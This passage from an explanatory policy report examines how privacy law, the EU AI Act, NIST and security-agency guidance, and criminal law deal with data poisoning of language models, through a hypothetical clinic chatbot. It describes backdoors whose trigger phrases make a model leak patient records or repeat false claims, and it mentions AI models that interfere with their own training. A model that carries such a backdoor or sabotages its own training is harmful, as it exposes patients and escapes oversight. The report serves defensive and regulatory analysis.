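Under Article 33, the clinic must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the risk is high, as it probably would be with medical records, Article 34 also requires the clinic to tell the affected patients without undue delay.

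The clinic shouldn't wait for proof of poisoning, because getting it might require retraining the model without the suspicious messages, which could take longer than 72 hours. An accidental leak can also be a breach, and Article 33 allows the clinic to supply details in stages.

Working out whom to tell would be harder. When someone copies a database, the clinic can list the patients in it. With a poisoned chatbot, staff could test each patient's details and still find nothing because they don't know the phrase that triggers the leak. The clinic might then have to warn everyone whose messages were among the 20,000 training examples.

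### Does a model contain personal data?

Regulators disagree about whether a trained model can contain personal data. If the clinic's model does, the GDPR applies when the clinic stores it or gives someone else a copy. If it doesn't, the GDPR applies to the training data, prompts and outputs, but not to the model's weights.

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, gives the clearest argument that language models contain no personal data. Its example is the name "Mia Müller", which a typical model splits into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". After training, the model's weights represent how such fragments relate across all the training text. The Court of Justice has treated data such as IP addresses and exam answers as personal because they point to a particular person. In the Commissioner's view, neither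 the fragments nor the relationships between them do.

One objection to this part of the argument is that a letter stored on a computer also consists of pieces that mean nothing separately, yet the whole file can contain personal data. Hamburg replies that nobody can fully reconstruct the training data from a model. But a patient can suffer harm if a model reproduces one message, even if nobody can recover the other 19,999.

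Hamburg also argues that extraction attacks don't settle whether a model contains personal data. Under the court's case law, information counts as personal data only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. Extraction takes expertise and time and may be illegal, and confirming that the output is real usually requires the original training data. Hamburg therefore concludes that people's rights apply to a chatbot's input and output but not to the model. It notes that Denmark's authority took a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

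The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, rejected any general rule that models are anonymous. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it meets two conditions:

- The likelihood of extracting personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant.
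- The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, is also insignificant.

Both conditions must hold for every person whose data went into training, against any means someone is reasonably likely to use. National authorities must judge each case by factors such as the training data, the training procedure, the cost of an attack and who can use the model. The clinic's public chatbot would probably need stronger evidence than a tool only its staff can use.

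The opinion guides national authorities but isn't a court ruling, and the Court of Justice hadn't decided the question when Hamburg published its paper. Germany's federal data protection authority, the BfDI (2025), has since stressed that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. That supports the technical part of the EDPB's reasoning but doesn't answer Hamburg's legal argument about effort.

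*Language models with and without personal data* (2024), an analysis by the law firm VISCHER, takes the middle position that whether a model contains personal data depends partly on who writes the prompts. On this view, a backdoored model might contain personal data for the attacker, who knows the trigger, but not for the clinic, which doesn't.

### How poisoning changes the answer

Hamburg's argument about effort is weaker for a poisoned model, because the attacker has done much of the work before training. The decoy attack by Al Mamun and colleagues, for example, needs very few queries once the model is trained. The attacker may also be able to check a stolen record number without the training data, by seeing whether the clinic's website accepts it. But planting the poison also takes effort and some knowledge of the records.

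Poisoning a clinic's data to steal records is very probably a crime, so a strict reading of Hamburg's point about illegal methods would exclude it from the means that count when deciding whether a model is anonymous. On that reading, a more clearly criminal attack would do less to weaken a claim of anonymity, which is an odd result.

The EDPB largely avoids this problem by asking authorities to consider unintended third parties and data that people obtain by accident. Once a model is prone to leaking, a patient might ask it an innocent question and receive someone else's details without breaking any law.

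The EDPB also says that a model designed to supply personal data from its training can't be anonymous. One of its examples is a model that imitates a particular person's voice. A model with the backdoor studied by Zhexin Zhang's team, which makes it repeat a customer's training questions, arguably fits this description too, although the attacker designed the backdoor and the customer doesn't know about it.

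Poisoning also makes it harder for the clinic to prove that its model is anonymous. If its testers send 3,000 extraction prompts and get no personal data, they can be 95% confident that the leak rate for prompts of that kind is below about 0.1% (3 ÷ 3,000). But that limit doesn't apply to prompts that contain an unknown trigger, which might extract personal data almost every time.

The EDPB similarly warns that a successful test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered. It suggests testing against membership inference and several ways of recovering training data. Its list of examples doesn't include poisoning, but it isn't meant to be complete. The opinion cites an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues, but only among research on extracting training data.

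Because the test applies to every individual, a low average leak rate isn't enough to meet it. Tramèr and colleagues found that poisoning most affects the records that look safest in a clean model.

Differential privacy would give the clinic better evidence, because its guarantee still holds when training data is poisoned, and the EDPB names it as a technique that authorities should look for. But the clinic would need a small privacy budget, since a large one may not prevent membership inference.

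If the clinic claims that its model is anonymous but can't document effective measures, the authority may conclude that the clinic has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. It may do so even if nobody has extracted any data from the model.

### What can the clinic correct?

Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, and Article 17 lets them have data erased in certain circumstances. Neither makes an exception for errors that an attacker caused. The doctor has to prove only that the claim about her is false, not that anyone poisoned the model.

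The EDPS works through a similar case, in which an employee complains that an institution's chatbot gives false information about their career. The institution finds no source for the error in its training data and says it can't correct it. After the employee sends a full transcript, including the prompts, the institution accepts the request and gives the model an instruction that stops it from repeating the false claim.

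This would help the clinic's doctor if patients got the false claim by asking an ordinary question. If it appeared only with a trigger, she might hear about it from a patient but be unable to reproduce it, so she would have no transcript to send. An instruction also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the claim could return when somebody phrases the question differently.

The clinic has several other options, but all have limits:

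| Correction | What it changes | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the false statement from the training files | Future models | The current model stays the same |
| Add an instruction or an output filter | Answers that the instruction or filter recognises | The claim in the weights, and answers in other wording |
| Train the model further on the true statement | The weights | Errors in tasks that depend on the fact |
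| Use machine unlearning | The weights | Traces of the poison |
| Fine-tune a fresh copy without the poison | Everything the model learned from the clinic's poisoned files | Poison in the original model, or any that staff didn't find |

What the clinic must do depends partly on whether the model contains personal data. On Hamburg's view, the doctor's rights apply only to the chatbot's inputs and outputs, so a reliable filter might be enough. The EDPS says an organisation needn't alter a model trained on the disputed data unless the model contains that data or someone can use the model to infer it. In that case the organisation may have to retrain the model, which would cost the clinic far less than the original developer.

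The leaked patient record is accurate, so there is nothing to correct, but the patient may be able to have it erased. Deleting the original message isn't enough if the model can still reproduce the record, and the unlearning experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues give reasons to doubt any quick method of removing it. Retraining without the message would be safer, but no change to the model could recover a copy that someone had already extracted.

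Both requests are easier to handle if the clinic knows where each training example came from, which is why the EDPS recommends traceable records. But a list showing which patient wrote which message is itself sensitive, so the clinic would have to protect it, limit who can see it and decide how long it needs the list.

### Do privacy regulators mention poisoning?

Most of the main international statements on privacy and generative AI describe how attackers extract data from a model, but not how they might corrupt the data that goes into it. The earliest, the G7 data protection and privacy authorities' *Statement on Generative AI* (2023), calls for protection against attacks that "invert" a model to recover personal information or that undermine privacy safeguards. Poisoning could do either, but the statement doesn't mention it.

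Later that year, the Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data protection authorities, issued its *Resolution on Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023). The resolution names model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model) and indirect prompt injection. Its section on accuracy says developers must filter training data to exclude "false or misleading" information. This requirement would cover poisoned data, but no developer could meet it fully, because fluent false claims get past filters.

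Canada's principles come closest to describing the kind of leak that poisoning can cause. Under these principles, any organisation that supplies its own data to a model should confirm that the data doesn't make it easier for outsiders to extract personal information. The clinic would have to consider this before fine-tuning on its patients' messages, whether or not anyone had tampered with them.

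| Document | Attacks it names | Provision most relevant to poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| G7 data protection and privacy authorities, 2023 | Inverting a model | Protect against attacks that undermine privacy measures |
| Global Privacy Assembly, 2023 | Indirect prompt injection and model inversion | Filter out false or misleading training data |
| Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2023 | Prompt injection, model inversion and jailbreaking (getting past safeguards) | Check that an organisation's own data doesn't make extraction easier |
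| EDPB, 2024 | Membership inference, model inversion, reconstruction and others | Consider how the training data and procedure affect the risk of identification |
| Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on the collection, use and disclosure of personal data* (2025) | Extracting or reconstructing personal data | Use high-quality datasets and protect personal data at every stage of training |

None of these documents uses the term "data poisoning" in its list of attacks. However, the EDPS's 2025 guidance on generative AI includes "unreliable training data" among the sources of security risk, a phrase that covers both planted and accidental errors. Its separate guidance on AI risks recommends testing systems with adversarial examples, inputs designed to cause mistakes. Such tests might expose a weakness in a finished model, but they wouldn't check its training data.

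The duties of accuracy and security apply to planted and accidental errors alike, so the omission doesn't create a legal gap. But a clinic that used these documents as a checklist could test carefully for extraction without ever checking who had write access to its training files.

### Complaints about false statements

People have complained to data protection authorities about chatbots' false statements, though the best-known complaints don't allege poisoning. In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Austria's authority that ChatGPT had given incorrect information about a public figure, including a wrong date of birth. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block certain answers about him but couldn't correct the error.

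In March 2025, noyb filed a complaint in Norway about a much more serious falsehood. ChatGPT had told a man that he had been convicted of murdering two of his children, and had mixed this with true details such as his home town. ChatGPT stopped making the claim after OpenAI gave it the ability to search the web, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model. A web search, like the instruction in the EDPS example, can correct an answer without changing the weights.

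A literature search found no published final decision on either complaint by December 2026, so it is still unclear whether blocking a false answer is enough or a developer must also change the model.

Italy's authority also temporarily suspended a generative AI service in 2023. The G7 data protection and privacy authorities reported that it lifted the suspension after improvements to transparency and people's rights. Ruschemeier's *Generative AI and Data Protection* notes that the EDPB set up a task force on ChatGPT. In Canada, OIPC BC's *Principles for responsible, trustworthy and privacy-protective generative AI technologies* suggest that regulators may come to treat generating and publishing false or defamatory information about a person as a prohibited purpose. Such a prohibition would apply more clearly to someone who poisoned a chatbot to defame the doctor than to the clinic.

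The search also found no enforcement action under data protection law over a poisoned model. An authority can often decide a complaint without investigating poisoning, because a false statement about a person is inaccurate whatever caused it. An authority that did want to investigate would have an advantage over journalists and researchers, because Article 58 allows it to order a company to hand over the information it needs, which could include training files and records of who supplied them.

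## Which AI laws and security agencies deal with data poisoning?

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires some companies to defend against data poisoning, but that rule covers few generative models and won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Most other official texts that mention poisoning are voluntary. Unlike the GDPR, these laws and guides can apply when no personal data is involved, so some of them could cover the clinic's bad drug advice.

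### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act sets its strictest technical requirements for "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (Annex III). AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk (Annex I).

Paragraph 5 of *Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack, including data poisoning, model poisoning (manipulation of pre-trained components used in training) and attacks on confidentiality.

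This covers both of the clinic's main worries, false advice and stolen records, but the wording is vague. "Where appropriate" lets the provider argue that a particular defence wasn't needed. It's also unclear whether an employee who is allowed to edit the training files counts as an unauthorised third party. Article 10 of the Act partly addresses the second problem by requiring training data for high-risk systems to be as free of errors as possible, whoever caused them.

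Whether the clinic's chatbot is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. If the clinic offers it to recommend treatment to individual patients, it could count as a medical device that needs outside approval, which would make it high-risk. If it only explains leaflets and books appointments, it probably isn't high-risk, even though a patient could ask it about ibuprofen.

### The July 2026 delay

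The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, partly because the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I.

The delay also affects which systems the rules will ever cover. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For example, if a company released a medical chatbot with an unnoticed backdoor in July 2028, just before the duties begin in August, Article 15 wouldn't apply to it unless the company later made such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

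### General-purpose models

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as the one the clinic downloaded. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025 under *Article 113* of the original Act, and the 2026 amendment didn't defer them (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). Developers of most such models must document where their training data came from and how they cleaned it, though many open models are exempt.

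Only models with "systemic risk" have a cybersecurity duty. Article 55 requires their developers to provide an adequate level of protection for the model and its physical infrastructure, but doesn't mention poisoning. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is six times the model's weights times its training tokens. For a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, that gives:

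6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10²³

This is about one-fourteenth of the threshold, so the provider of a small open model that a clinic might choose would normally have no duties under Article 55. The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

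The clinic wouldn't take on the developer's duties by fine-tuning the model. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, it generally would only if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing used for the original training. Three passes through the clinic's 20,000 examples, at about 400 tokens each, come to about 24 million tokens, or 0.00016% of the original 15 trillion.

### What the code of practice adds

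The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how developers can meet these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

The chapter mentions corrupted training data in two places. The first suggests ways for developers to gather information about a risk, such as web searches, expert interviews and reviews of training data for signs of poisoning or tampering. These are only examples, so a developer could choose other methods.

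The second is firmer and requires developers who sign the code to check training data for signs of tampering, or use another measure that achieves the same goal, to reduce the risk of sabotage. The requirement is in a list of protections against insiders, including AI models that interfere with their own training. The code doesn't specify how much data to check or what counts as a sign of tampering.

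This firmer requirement also has a large exemption. It doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, and it stops applying once the developer publishes the model's own weights, even though those weights still contain any backdoor the model had.

The code's description of attackers focuses on break-ins. Its standard outside threat is a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Someone who poisons training data by planting web pages needs far less money and never has to enter the developer's network.

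The code's reporting rules may be more useful once poisoning has caused harm, because they apply whatever the cause. Developers have to send an initial report within 10 days of learning that their model was involved in a death, or 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, and can supply the analysis of the cause later. If a patient bled seriously after following a chatbot's advice, the developer could report the case before anyone knew whether poisoned data was responsible.

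Taken together, the EU rules leave many generative models without a specific duty to defend against poisoning:

| Model or system | Article 15(5) | Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that explains leaflets and books appointments | No | No |
| A chatbot that is a high-risk medical device | From 2 August 2028 | No |
| A small open model | Only as part of a high-risk system | No |
| One of the most powerful general-purpose models | Only as part of a high-risk system | Yes |

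### How NIST classifies poisoning

The United States has no equivalent of Article 15 of the EU AI Act, but much of the field's vocabulary comes from its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For generative models, the index of the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists data poisoning under both availability and integrity. It also lists backdoor poisoning and targeted poisoning, which changes a model's answers to particular queries, under integrity.

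The index is less precise on privacy, where it lists backdoor poisoning and a broad category called "training data attacks". The poisoning that Tramèr and colleagues used to expose other people's records has no trigger, so it fits only the broad category. For misuse, the index lists only prompt injection, although the text describes a poisoned phrase that switches off a model's safeguards. An organisation that used the index as a checklist could miss that attack.

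The taxonomy suggests treating a model as an untrusted part of a system, in addition to using hash checks and filtering. For example, the clinic could block its chatbot from opening patients' files, which would limit the damage from an undetected backdoor.

NIST says its guidance is voluntary and creates neither a legal standard nor a legal defence. It also does not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the use. The March 2025 edition was still current in December 2026, and its NIST status page listed only small corrections from 2025.

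### Advice on web-scale data

The most detailed government advice on poisoned training data is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to read the advice.

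The guidance draws heavily on the research by Carlini and colleagues, and gives different advice for three kinds of dataset:

| Dataset | Main risk | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of web addresses, such as COYO-700M | Lapsed domains | Publish hashes, discard files that don't match, and recheck the sources periodically |
| Snapshots of sites that the public can edit, such as Wikipedia | Well-timed false edits | Copy pages in random order, hold edits for review, and use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified |
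| General web crawls | Nobody has vetted the pages, and there is no original version to compare them with | Rely on material that many different sites agree on |

The last piece of advice is the hardest to follow. The agencies suggest, for example, trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. That would stop someone who controls a single site, but the Pravda network's claims could pass because it publishes the same articles on hundreds of sites. A true statement about one of the clinic's doctors might appear on only two pages and fail.

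In their guidance, the agencies advise organisations that can't check a web crawl properly to avoid using one until better ways of establishing trust exist. Few developers of large language models could follow that advice without giving up most of their training data. The agencies also concede that they can't prescribe exact methods for filtering out malicious data, and call such filtering "a best-effort endeavor".

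For a small organisation such as the clinic, the agencies' most practical advice is to ask whoever supplies a dataset or model to certify that it contains no known compromised data. The word "known" weakens this protection, because a supplier that had never looked for poison could honestly sign. The clinic would learn more by also asking which checks the supplier had run and what the results were. The guidance encourages suppliers to provide test results.

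Two other suggestions fit poorly with the research. The agencies recommend adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned data, but in experiments by Souly and colleagues, the same small number of poisoned documents created a backdoor even when there was far more clean data. The agencies also say that sudden, dramatic changes in a system are more likely to come from an attack, and slow ones from natural drift. But a model poisoned before its release may show no change, because it has behaved the same way since its first day.

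### Newer and related guidance

The NSA and its partners published another guide in March 2026, covering the whole AI supply chain. CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* reports that the guide lists data poisoning and techniques for extracting training data among the risks. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* adds that it covers six components, from training data to outside services, and that buyers should use it to decide what to ask of vendors. The guide complements the 2025 advice on data and doesn't appear to replace it.

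The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) also names data poisoning as one of the risks that distinguish AI from other software. The code is voluntary, but the government intended it to form the basis of an international standard.

### Numerical limits in China

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. Unlike the Western documents, it gives numerical limits for training data. Before collecting data from a source, a provider has to check a random sample, and must reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. The provider also has to test the finished training set:

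| Check | Minimum sample | Share that must pass |
|---|---|---|
| By people | 4,000 items | 96% |
| By keywords or automatic classifiers | 10% of the data | 98% |

An item fails if it presents any of 31 listed risks. Most concern prohibited political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. The list also includes inaccurate content in services with special safety needs, such as medical information, so a false statement about ibuprofen could fail. The checks don't distinguish deliberately poisoned data from other bad content.

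The standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators rely on it when they assess generative AI services offered to the public. China's binding 2023 rules require providers of these services to use lawful sources and to improve the accuracy of their training data. The committee behind the standard had also listed poisoned training data as a risk in its non-binding 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework.

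In August 2025, China's Ministry of State Security publicly warned about poisoned AI data. It said that a model's harmful output rises by 11.2% when 0.01% of its training text is false, and by 7.2% when 0.001% is false. The ministry attributed these figures only to "research".

The figures probably come from the vaccine experiment by Alber and colleagues, because TechSpot's account of it also gives just over 7% at the lower rate. But TechSpot describes this as the share of answers with incorrect information, not as an increase. If that experiment is the source, the figures describe research models trained on false medical articles, and don't show how much harm the same share of false text would do in other models or on other subjects.

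### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The frameworks must cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, but the law doesn't mention data poisoning.

Developers also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and poisoning could count as one in two main ways. The first is unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, a model's weights that results in death or injury. Poisoned data changes the weights, but the developer makes the change by training the model, so it's debatable whether the modification is unauthorised. The second is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which covers only certain scenarios, such as a cyberattack. It also has to involve more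 than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so one patient's bleeding would be far below the threshold.

Two similar laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act requires safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, reports that Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could ask how a developer checks its training data, but neither account describes a duty specific to poisoning. All three laws target the largest developers, so none would impose duties on the clinic.

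### Is planting poison a crime?

These laws regulate the companies that build or use AI. An attacker is more likely to face prosecution under older computer-crime laws. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation by knowingly sending information or code. "Damage" includes any impairment to the integrity of data or a program, which could cover a poisoned model. Penalties can be higher if the offence affects someone's medical care.

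How clearly this law applies depends on how the poison gets in:

| What the attacker does | Is it likely to be an offence under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Breaks into the clinic's server and changes training files | Yes |
| Works at the clinic and misuses permission to edit the files | Probably, if they meant to cause damage |
| Registers as a patient and sends false messages | Uncertain, because the clinic invited messages |
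| Buys a lapsed domain and replaces its pictures | Uncertain, because the attacker owns the domain |
| Publishes a false web page that a developer's crawler collects | Doubtful, because the developer chose to copy the page |

Prosecutors would also have to prove intent. That could be difficult for a false web page, since many people publish false statements that they believe. Intent would be easier to prove for Poison Fountain, which says on its website that it wants to damage AI systems. Its members could reply that they only publish text, and that nobody forces a developer to train on it. Artists who use Nightshade have a stronger version of this defence, because they alter their own pictures to discourage copying.

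EU law has a similar gap. A 2013 directive requires member states to criminalise intentionally altering computer data without the right to do so. An intruder who rewrites patients' messages clearly does this, but someone who only adds invented messages may not have altered any existing data. The directive also covers entering data into a system, but only if this seriously hinders or interrupts the system's operation. Adding poisoned data may not meet that condition if the chatbot still runs normally and gives one piece of dangerous advice.

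Other laws may apply even when computer-crime law doesn't. An attacker who spreads the false claim that one of the clinic's doctors has lost her licence could face a defamation suit, and one who uses stolen patient records could be prosecuted for fraud. But the attacker is hard to find, because nothing in a poisoned model shows who poisoned it.

### Does any of them set a measurable test?

| Instrument | Binding? | Who is covered | Names poisoning? | Date of effect |
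|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Yes | Providers of high-risk systems | Yes | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Developers of models with systemic risk | No | 2 August 2025 |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | No | Developers of such models who sign it | Yes | Published July 2025 |
| NIST taxonomy | No | Anyone who builds or uses AI | Yes | Published March 2025 |
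| Joint guidance on AI data security | No | Mainly organisations that use AI | Yes | Published May 2025 |
| Joint guidance on the AI supply chain | No | Organisations that build, buy or use AI | Yes | Published March 2026 |
| UK code on AI cybersecurity | No | Organisations that choose to follow it | Yes | Published January 2025 |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Formally no, but regulators use it | Providers of public generative AI services | Not in its sampling checks | 1 November 2025 |
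| California's SB 53 | Yes | Developers of the most powerful models | No | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Large frontier developers | No specific duty reported | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes | Large frontier developers | No specific duty reported | Start of 2027 |

None of these sets a minimum level of resistance to poisoning. Article 15 only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55 and is intended to inform that work.

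China's standard has real pass marks, but they are far too loose to catch most poisoning. Suppose a web-scale training set has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned. The expected number of poisoned documents in a random sample of 4,000 is:

4,000 × 250 ÷ 1 billion = 0.001

The reviewers would therefore have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing even one. The clinic's files have 40 poisoned examples among 20,000, so a sample of 4,000 would contain about eight. Even if the reviewers recognised all eight, 99.8% of the sample would pass and the clinic would meet the 96% requirement. It would be likely to fail only if it had more than about 800 poisoned examples.

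Outsiders also lack the information to apply a stricter test. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, explained data poisoning to lawmakers, including the use of expired domains. But the developers GAO met didn't disclose detailed information about their training data, so GAO couldn't evaluate how well they select and clean it.

A regulator could get around some of this secrecy by testing the filters instead of the data. It could give a developer harmless, marked documents that imitate known kinds of poison and have the developer mix them into a copy of its raw data. The regulator could then measure how many of these documents the filters remove and how much good text they discard. Regulators could compare the results between companies, although the results would be of little use for judging how well the filters catch kinds of poison that the regulator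 hadn't thought to include.
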